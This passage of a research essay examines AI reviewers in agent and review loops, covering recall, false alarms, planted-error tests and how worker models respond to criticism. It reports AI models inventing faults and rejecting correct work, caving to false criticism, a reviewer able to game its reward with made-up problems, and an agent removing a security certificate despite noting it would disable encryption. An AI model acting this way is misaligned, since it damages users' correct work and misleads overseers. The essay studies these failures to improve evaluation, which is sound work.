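Agents also often fail to act on evidence of an error when they have access to the record. Wang and colleagues found that evidence against the error had appeared before the failure in 68 of 95 failed runs (72%). In 41 of those runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these make up 88% of the 68 runs. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven.

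These figures describe whole systems, and many of the agents involved were not dedicated reviewers. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and rescued the task. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Estimating that would require examining successful runs in the same way.

Separate copies of Claude read the runs and filled in a structured record for each. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well these records agreed with human readings. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the origin of the error with the step that humans had marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of the runs that humans had labeled. This check supports Claude's placement of the errors more than the claims about unused evidence.

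Some runs also ended abnormally. In 55% of those from one system, Magentic-One, the supporting software supplied a final answer that no agent had written, mostly after the model provider's content filter caused a crash. Agents in those runs may have had less time to act on what they had seen.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have found 74% of the errors, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a reviewer. In 29 runs, a problem was flagged, yet no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. The system typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Detecting more errors would therefore not have been enough in those runs, because the error also had to be reported to an agent that would correct it.

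### Where reviewers spend their attention

A review can be accurate and still focus on the wrong faults. The most detailed evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

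GPT-5.2 reached a combined score of 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from those of the top-rated humans. The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms had no close match among the human reviewers' criticisms.

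The AI reviews were also much shorter, averaging 4.2 criticisms compared with 8.8 in the human reviews, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five. A human who adds several small suggestions to a list of serious problems may score lower per criticism without having missed anything. In comparisons of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matches or beats the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to CMU Paper Reviewer, the study's website.

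Kim and colleagues found 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of the methods of particular subfields, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues. With only five places available, an exaggerated minor issue can also displace a serious one. The section on research agents covers what happens when a worker gives serious and minor criticisms equal weight.

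AI reviewers may also overlook novelty. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list a failure to recognise or reward novelty among the known concerns about AI reviewing, citing Shin and colleagues (2025). A reviewer can check a calculation using the paper alone, but it has to know the earlier literature to judge whether a result is new. A research agent whose reviewer neglects novelty could therefore produce a technically sound report of something already known.

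Adding more AI reviewers may not uncover many more faults. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the overlap between criticisms from different AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between human reviewers. So when three AI reviewers all raise a point, or all fail to mention a fault, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three people working independently.

In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) note that models asked simply to list a paper's limitations often give generic ones, such as dataset bias. To widen coverage, they used separate agents to extract the limitations stated in the paper, examine its methods, act as a peer reviewer and consult related papers. They report that, compared with a single prompt, this raised coverage by 15.51% with GPT-4o mini and 4.41% with the smaller Llama 3 8B.

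Coverage here is the share of known limitations that the system found. Authors and human reviewers identified these limitations, about 19 per paper, in 2,700 conference papers, so a real flaw that they all missed would not count.

The system also has a feedback step that returns weak items to the agent that wrote them. Such a step can improve or remove listed items without finding missing ones, so precision, the share of listed limitations that are genuine, may rise while coverage falls. An operator who measures only precision would see an improvement even if the final list left out more real problems.

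Review length involves a similar trade-off, because a strict limit on the number of points makes a review more precise but leaves less room for real faults. CMU Paper Reviewer reports 95.5% precision for its own system, which raises 4.7 points per paper on average. Two other services raise 11.1 and 18.6 points, with precision just under 60%. But the CMU system best balances precision and coverage when it may raise up to 15 points.

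### Do highly rated reviews catch more errors?

King and Worthington make the strongest case for AI reviewers, using 124 draft papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review work before it goes to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

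GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge may prefer AI writing, King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked individual claims against the papers.

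The earlier comparisons they cite were less consistent. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, but editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. The newer result may reflect better models, though the papers and methods also differ.

These results are good evidence that a current AI review can be useful to read and mostly accurate. They are much weaker evidence about recall. Suppose a paper has ten serious flaws and a review explains three clearly. A reader who doesn't know about the other seven may give that review top marks. Neither the editors nor the AI judge had a complete list of the errors in each paper, and King and Worthington say they did not measure how much revisions improved the papers.

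The overlap between reviewers roughly indicates how much they miss. Kim and colleagues found that one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a given human review, while a second human raised 26%. If reviewers found problems independently and every problem were equally easy to see, each would find about a quarter of the total. But reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems, so the true share is probably lower. Many of the points are also matters of judgement, so these figures don't measure recall for definite errors.

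Both studies also concern papers by human authors. In a review loop, the worker is another model and may share the reviewer's gaps in knowledge, so the high ratings might not carry over.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

An operator can measure a reviewer's recall directly by planting errors. The operator takes answers confirmed to be right, copies each one, changes one thing to make the copy wrong, and checks that it is wrong. The reviewer then sees the originals and the altered copies in random order, in separate sessions, without knowing that some contain planted errors. The operator calculates recall from the altered copies and the false-alarm rate from the originals.

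Tests of a reviewer should include several kinds of error, because a reviewer with a good average can still miss every error of one kind. The verifier that Polat and colleagues built caught 82% of wrong molecular formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies. With Qwen3-235B, it caught none of 57 wrong formation energies. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it caught almost no wrong formulas, because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts that the software could not read.

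For a research agent, a test might include these kinds:

| Kind of error | How to plant it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Replace a real source with an invented one | Access to the sources |
| Misread result | Swap two figures from a results table | The original results |
| Missing requirement | Delete a part that the user asked for | The user's full request |
| Wrong method | Replace a fair comparison with one that favours the claim | Knowledge of the field |
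| Contradicting evidence | Change a conclusion so that it conflicts with an earlier log | The whole record |
| False novelty | Present a known result as new | Access to earlier literature |

The operator should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer's criticism identifies it. A reviewer might reject a report because of its formatting and overlook an invented source. It would have rejected a wrong answer, but the worker would have no reason to check the source. It therefore helps to report both the share of altered answers that the reviewer rejected and the share in which it found the planted error.

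Measuring a reviewer's recall on each kind of error requires a separate sample of that kind. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 30% to 70%. If it catches 50 of 100, the interval is about 40% to 60%. Twenty examples can therefore reveal that a reviewer nearly always misses one kind of error, but they are too few to distinguish between two reviewers of similar quality.

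Measured recall also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of misread results and 20% of poor methods. A test with equal numbers of each would give a recall of 55%. If four out of five real errors are poor methods, its recall in use would be only 34%. The operator can correct for this by grading a sample of the worker's real answers to find how often each kind of error occurs, then weighting the reviewer's recall for each kind by that frequency.

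A reviewer needs an acceptable false-alarm rate as well as high recall. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged an answer when repeated attempts disagreed. It raised recall for formation energies from 19% to about 94%, where the software could read the values. But it also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and accuracy did not improve. Without the original, unaltered answers in the test, the change would have looked successful.

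Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. An artificial change may clash with the text around it, whereas a worker that misunderstands a problem usually writes a consistent explanation of its wrong answer. Planted errors also do not come from the worker's mistaken beliefs, so they cannot show whether the reviewer shares those beliefs. The test should therefore include real failures. An operator can collect these by saving the worker's answers and grading them later, then pairing each wrong one with a right answer from another attempt, as BOBA did.

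The same set of errors can help the operator find out why a reviewer misses them. If recall rises when the operator removes the worker's explanation, the reviewer was probably following it too closely. If recall rises when the reviewer gets the full record, it had been missing information. If access to a database raises recall, that suggests the reviewer lacked knowledge. The operator should change one of these at a time and track the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that simply rejects more answers will also have higher recall.

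## False alarms on work that was already right

A false alarm can only happen on a right answer, so a better worker gives the reviewer more opportunities to raise one.

### What share of rejections is justified

Let p again be the share of answers that are wrong. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, gives a formula for the share of alarms that point to a real error:

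share justified = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

In Tanveer's experiment, self-review flagged 85% of the incorrect work and 35% of the correct work. The table applies those rates to workers of different quality.

| Worker is right | Wrong answers rejected, per 100 tasks | Right answers rejected, per 100 tasks | Share of rejections justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40.8 | 18.2 | 69% |
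| 75% | 21.3 | 26.3 | 45% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 31.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 4.3 | 33.3 | 11% |

The reviewer is the same in every row, but the share of its rejections that are false alarms rises as the worker gets more accurate. Once the worker is right more than about 71% of the time, most rejections are false alarms.

If this reviewer caught every error, the share of its alarms that are justified would rise only from 21% to 24% for the worker that is right 90% of the time. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise that share to 35%. Tanveer's reviewer from another model family, with 56% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, would reach about 76%, although the 2% rate is based on a single false alarm among 52 right answers.

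The 21% is also uncertain. The cautious method in *MedPhysBench* combines the unfavourable ends of the two 95% intervals. By that method the share could be as low as 14%, while the favourable ends give 32%. If a better worker's errors are also harder to catch, even fewer rejections will be justified.

The open-source project behind curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, paid people to report security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%, and the project closed the programme permanently.

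### Snorkel's easy and hard tasks

The arithmetic suggests that review should do more harm on tasks the worker finds easy, and Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports this pattern. The company had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini answer 50 visual reasoning tasks, then criticise and try to improve their own answers for five rounds. It grouped the tasks by the model's first score.

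| Model | First score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after five rounds | Tasks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% or more | 98.1% | 56.9% | 8 worse, 0 better |
| o4-mini | 75% or more | 94.2% | 78.4% | 5 worse, 0 better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 35% | 0% | 60% | 3 better, 0 worse |
| o4-mini | Under 35% | 0% | 20% | 1 better, 0 worse |

Snorkel AI attributes the losses to invented faults. In one case, a correct "yes" became "no" because the model reported a two-pixel discrepancy that did not exist.

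These percentages are based on very few tasks. The company does not give the group sizes, but the changes in the averages limit how large the groups could be. No task can gain more than 100 points, so if three tasks raised the average by 60 points, the group had at most five tasks. By the same reasoning, Claude's easy group had at most 19.

Grouping tasks by their first score also creates a statistical problem called regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving every task and answers each one twice, without any criticism. Its accuracy falls from 100% to about 70% on the tasks it got right the first time, and rises from 0% to about 70% on the tasks it got wrong. Review seems to hurt easy tasks and help hard ones, even though the model only answered a second time.

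Regression to the mean could account for the whole rise on the hard tasks, where a score of zero could not fall anyway. It is less convincing as a full explanation of Claude's fall, because Claude would have needed a lot of luck to score 98% on tasks where its true accuracy was about 57%. Regression to the mean also leaves the overall average unchanged, whereas Snorkel AI reports a 10% drop across all tasks. So some of the harm is probably real, but its size on easy tasks is very uncertain.

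The company ran this test itself and published it in a blog post, which reports no control in which the models answered again without criticism. An operator can avoid regression to the mean by using one set of attempts to sort the tasks and another to measure the effect of review.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own answers to puzzles and planning problems. Performance improved when a reliable external checker judged the answers, and simply asking for another try after each failed check kept most of the benefit.

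### Why reviewers find faults that aren't there

Asking a model to review work implies that there is an error to find. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models short Python functions and asked whether each met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

The third prompt produced more false alarms than the first for every model on all three test sets. On one set, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 73%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 26% to 36%. Under the stricter review, GPT-4o caught the last four faulty functions it had been accepting, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones.

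That prompt gives a reviewer two further steps to complete only if it finds a fault, so "no problem" may look like an incomplete answer. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its own explanation in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected code that the explanation supported. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it mostly accepted code while describing a fault in it.

Some of these false alarms may be reasonable disagreements, because a short requirement can have more than one sensible reading and the test set has only one reference solution for each. The models, most of which are now old, also had to judge the code without running it.

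Training can also encourage a reviewer to invent faults. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer of mathematical proofs by rewarding it for matching human experts' scores. They point out that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score while describing problems that did not exist. In a review loop, the worker would then try to fix the wrong thing.

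Their solution was a second model that checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised average review quality from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. The second model also measured that quality, so the gain may partly reflect its biases.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AdvancedMathBench* that a reviewer trained mostly on flawed proofs can become biased towards rejection. They had collected about 2,000 expert judgements of difficult proofs, most of which contained errors, so they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired and other models had approved.

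Finally, a reviewer may not know that something is acceptable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models rejected correct code because they misunderstood a statement or could not see a standard library component that the code used. *MARQ* (2026) gives models systems-engineering knowledge for checking written requirements. This knowledge reduced the median share of sound requirements that Claude Opus 5 wrongly flagged on the "Conforming" criterion from 67% to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's false alarms remained high on other criteria even with the added knowledge, so missing knowledge is not the only cause.

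### CriticGPT and the cost of being thorough

OpenAI met the same trade-off in an early attempt to train a reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and rate several critiques of each altered program, then used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

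CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT was therefore finding errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not uncover a serious problem, which is unsurprising for answers that had already passed one inspection.

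CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than humans did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so more often than people working alone, but less often than CriticGPT alone. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or petty one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing how strongly the selection favored longer ones. They did not know which balance would most improve the final model.

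OpenAI's later code reviewer favours fewer and more reliable comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. They explain the new choice with a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 30. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 44% chance of being correct. Tanveer's self-review would meet that standard if the worker were right no more than about 75% of the time. If the worker were right 90% of the time, the average rejection would waste about 21 minutes more than it saved.

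Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run programs helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. In use, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since a developer may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

### False alarms in proof checking

Current models differ in how they judge mathematical proofs. Kong and colleagues had experts judge 888 proofs written by models, then asked eleven models to judge the same proofs. The last two columns give the results of the formula above for four of those models.

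| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Rejections justified if 52% of proofs are valid | Rejections justified if 90% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 4% | 91% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 6% | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73% | 21% | 76% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 33% | 64% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of these at separating valid proofs from invalid ones. But with a strong worker, a rejection from Claude Opus 4.8 would be about twice as likely to be justified as one from GPT-5.5, though Claude would also accept most of the invalid proofs.

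A critic may correctly reject an answer but give the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts' account of the error, GPT-5.5's recall dropped from 73% to 55%. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have given the worker incomplete or misleading advice.

All eleven models accepted a larger share of invalid proofs than the share of valid proofs they rejected, so missed errors were the bigger weakness here. The proofs were also unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues had kept those on which an earlier model gave inconsistent verdicts. Another proof grader, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), erred almost equally in both directions, scoring 12.2% of solutions more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. Language models are not always too harsh, so an operator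 has to measure whether a particular reviewer tends to be too harsh or too lenient.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a small test in which models judged 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. Over three trials, GPT-5.4 rejected an average of 2.7 of the valid proofs. The Codex version, instructed to be strict, rejected 3.7 and caught only slightly more of the invalid ones. Many of the objections in the test concerned things that specialists take for granted.

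Sun then built a reviewer that expands each step of a proof and checks every outside theorem the proof relies on. It caught all ten invalid proofs but still failed to verify three valid ones. One of the three assumed a certain group was linear, which is a convention in that field but not part of the general definition. The reviewer accepted that proof once it had the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

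In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". This suggests that asking for faults doesn't always produce false alarms, but Sun suspects that the model had already encountered public discussions of these proofs, so it may not be a fair counterexample.

### False remarks and trivial ones

A false remark describes a fault that does not exist. A trivial remark is true but does not affect whether the answer solves the problem. In the pen problem, "13 packs hold only 144 pens" is false, because they hold 156. "13 packs leave six pens over" is true but trivial, since the school needs at least 150. If the reviewer rejects the answer because of either remark, the rejection is a false alarm.

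Whether a remark is trivial depends on what the user needs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 model solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. In 22 of them, the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of thought, a side claim, or a calculation that did not change the conclusion. The other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. All 24 errors are trivial to someone who wants only the final answer, but not to someone who plans to publish the reasoning.

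The balance between invented bugs and nitpicks varies. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that 87% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of faulty logic, a boundary error, a misread requirement or a breach of an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. CriticGPT's raters answered a single question about whether a critique contained any invented bugs or nitpicks, so their ratings cannot separate the two.

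The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer can support a claim of faulty logic with an input on which the program fails, and the operator can check the claim by running the program on that input. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested a related filter that ran both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. The filter overturned the rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix failed or made no difference. The average false-alarm rate on one test set fell from 55% to 16%. However, that set came with good reference tests, and a developer who has those may not need the reviewer's opinion.

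Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for such a check. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Running the program won't remove trivial remarks, because they are true. The operator has to say which faults are serious enough to justify rejection. Trębacz and colleagues note that even correct comments about style can have negative value, for example when they point out a typo in a private research notebook.

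### Testing a reviewer on work known to be right

The planted-error test already includes unaltered answers, so it also measures the false-alarm rate. To learn what kinds of false alarms a reviewer raises, the operator has to read its remarks on those answers.

The answers used to test a reviewer should come from the worker itself, since the reviewer may recognise published solutions. They should also go through the same prompt and software as live work. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) ran such a test on a model that compares answers with an answer key, using constructed cases that included empty answers. All three of the model's mistakes were on empty answers, so a test using only ordinary answers would have missed them.

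Someone who knows the subject then sorts each remark as false, trivial or important. An important remark means that the answer was not right after all, and it should leave the test set. The operator can then report four figures:

- the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects
- the average number of false remarks per answer
- the average number of trivial remarks per answer
- the share of answers on which the reviewer reports nothing

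The first figure can be good while the others are poor. A reviewer might accept every right answer but attach five petty suggestions to each, and a worker that tries to follow them all could still break something. The next section covers how workers respond to criticism, including when the company Imbue had patches reviewed that were already correct.

A reviewer that never objects would pass this test perfectly, so the operator should report its recall alongside these figures. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports both for its own auditor, with a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If 90% of the work were sound, only about one in six of that auditor's objections would be justified.

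## How the worker responds to criticism

A false alarm damages an answer only if the worker acts on it, and workers differ widely in how often they do. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 recent models the same false accusations about correct work. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%.

Sound criticism can also lead to a bad result. The worker may ignore it, accept it but replace one wrong answer with another, or make the requested fix and then change something nobody had criticised. The final score doesn't distinguish these failures, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, telling a worker to take criticism more seriously will probably make it use more sound criticism but also accept more false criticism.

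### Ignoring criticism

Ignoring a false alarm is harmless, although in Tanveer's experiment it hid how poor the self-reviewer was. Ignoring sound criticism wastes the review.

*Precise but Uncoupled* compared two systems built from the same model on 4,181 olympiad problems: a pipeline with a separate reviewer and a group discussion between three copies of the model. In the pipeline, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% of warnings in the group. Yet the pipeline solved fewer problems, 85.2% against 89.2%. Its worker changed the answer after only about a third of the useful criticisms, while the group did so after nearly all of them. The repair rate was 5% for the pipeline and 29% for the group.

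The likely reason is how the criticism reaches the worker. In the pipeline, the worker receives it as separate advice and can acknowledge it but still submit the same answer. In the group, all three models read the criticism as part of a discussion, and an answer goes forward only when all three approve it.

Ignored criticism probably explains only part of the gap. If the uptake and repair rates have the same denominator, about 15% of the pipeline's changes after useful criticism produced a right answer, compared with 31% of the group's, so the pipeline's worker also did worse when it acted on criticism. The group also used about 50% more tokens. Precision doesn't account for errors that a reviewer never mentions, so the more precise reviewer was not necessarily better.

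Two changes to the pipeline tested the explanation more directly. Requiring the worker to acknowledge each criticism lowered final accuracy. The requirement may not have helped because a model can easily write an acknowledgement without reconsidering its answer. Placing the criticism in the worker's working context led it to adopt somewhat more of the criticism, but the group still did better.

Workers seem to ignore criticism selectively. Tanveer's worker and both systems in *Precise but Uncoupled* acted on sound criticism far more often than on false alarms, which looks like good judgement.

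A simpler explanation is that the worker solves the problem again and tends to reach the same answer when it knows how to solve it. Zhang's experiment, described earlier, supports this because Llama-3.1-70B was selective in the same way when it reconsidered its answers without criticism.

An operator can separate the two explanations by sending some answers back with only a neutral request to check them. If real criticism produces no larger difference in how the worker treats right and wrong answers than that request does, the worker probably isn't using the content of the criticism. Its right answers are then safe only on problems it solves reliably, and false alarms will do more damage on harder problems.

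### Yielding to false criticism

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five models gave up right answers. Each model answered a question as the worker, and a copy of it then objected as the reviewer. In one version, the reviewer objected only to right answers, using invented evidence, so the fall in accuracy shows how many right answers the worker abandoned.

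The table shows that number as a share of each worker's right answers, calculated from the reported accuracies after one round. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and WinoGrande contains sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve.

| Worker | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 38% | 55% |
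| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 63% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 7% | 15% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on ARC-Challenge before the criticism, at 96.5% and 97.6%, but GPT-4o then abandoned about 15 times as many of its right answers. A worker's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will hold up under review. The two models that resisted best, o3-mini and o4-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step. Even they gave up many more right answers on the hardest test. All five models were told to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted.

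Criticism lowered accuracy even when it included no evidence. Simply saying that the answer seemed wrong reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 96.5% to 76.0%, and o4-mini's from 98% to 93%.

Ming and colleagues also tested a reviewer that objected to every answer. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o repaired 58% of its wrong answers under this reviewer, but it had so few that the repairs added only two percentage points to its accuracy, while changing correct answers to wrong ones removed 44. On GPQA Diamond, one version of this reviewer raised Gemma's accuracy from 32.6% to 36.7%. As the break-even condition implies, a worker that is usually wrong can gain even from a reviewer that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

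More convincing criticism lowered accuracy further. Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 68.0% when Qwen itself raised the objections and to 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 did. Ming and colleagues also collected 1,282 questions for which a web search had found sources supporting a different answer. When the reviewer quoted those sources, most of the models lost more than 50% in accuracy, with o4-mini the main exception. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because a question with published support for two answers may not have a single right one.

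Over four rounds of repeated criticism, GPT-4o and Qwen often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, so the final answer depended partly on when the loop stopped.

These figures measure how a worker responds to a false alarm, not how much damage an ordinary loop does. A reviewer that tries to be accurate raises fewer false alarms. If GPT-4o abandoned 45% of the right answers that a reviewer rejected, a reviewer with a 2% false-alarm rate would make it abandon about 1% of all its right answers. A reviewer with the 35% rate of Tanveer's self-review would make it abandon about 16%. An honest mistake may also be less persuasive than an argument designed to mislead.

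*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models can be both stubborn and easily swayed. In experiments with Gemma 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them reluctant to change it. But they gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. This departs from Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence.

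Suppose a worker is 80% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and a reviewer that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The worker's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the disagreement multiplies them by 30/70, which leaves 12 to 7, or about 63%. The worker should become less sure but keep its answer. If it treated the reviewer as 90% reliable, its confidence would drop to 31% and it would switch. (The calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for similar models.)

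#### Disagreement among several models

Being outnumbered can also put pressure on a model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested debates in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question, then read the others' answers and reasoning and answered again, for two rounds. They compared the majority vote before the debate with the one after it.

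Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten groups on CommonSenseQA. The largest loss was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. A group with one model of each kind gained 5.6 points on the same exam. Many of the differences are too small to trust. For example, a group of two GPT-4o-mini models and one Mistral fell from 82.8% to 80.8% on MMLU, but each score has a standard error of almost three points.

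Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

In a debate, every model is both worker and critic, so the result doesn't apply directly to a review loop. But it does suggest a risk in giving one worker several reviewers. AI reviewers tend to raise the same points, and the worker may treat a mistake shared by three of them as three separate reasons to change its answer.

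#### False blame for finished work

The models in those two studies are now old, but recent models still give in to criticism. Mao and colleagues used 365 tasks in which an agent was given correct work and records that supported it. The agent then saw a false claim, in a message or a file, that the work had caused a later problem. The evidence against the claim was in a system the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for that evidence.

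In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable the site's encrypted connections, but it removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

When stronger models damaged the work, they had often first cited the evidence supporting it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 20% of runs, and it had cited that evidence in 59% of those. Qwen-3.5-9B damaged the work in 60% of runs, nearly always after accepting the blame. A language model judged whether each agent had used the evidence, and it agreed with human experts in 88% of the runs they checked. The damage figures don't depend on that judge, because a program replayed later events, such as visits to the website, and counted the failures.

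The surrounding software also mattered. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in 43% in a similar tool, OpenCode. MiniMax-M3 damaged the work less often in OpenCode (33%) than in Claude Code (42%). A worker's resistance to false criticism is therefore best tested in the software where the worker will run.

Mao and colleagues then required agents to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 together, damage fell from 42% of runs to 13%. But every accusation in the test was false, so a worker that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how much sound criticism the rule would also block, which a developer would need to know before adopting it.

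### Accepting criticism but repairing badly

A worker can be right to change its answer and still get the new one wrong. As noted earlier, Nilayam and colleagues found that 53–94% of changed answers were wrong. The table compares that share with the change in accuracy when three copies of a model debated. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and this test used the harder ones.

| Model and test | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
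|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 94% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 84% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 79% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 73% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 53% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

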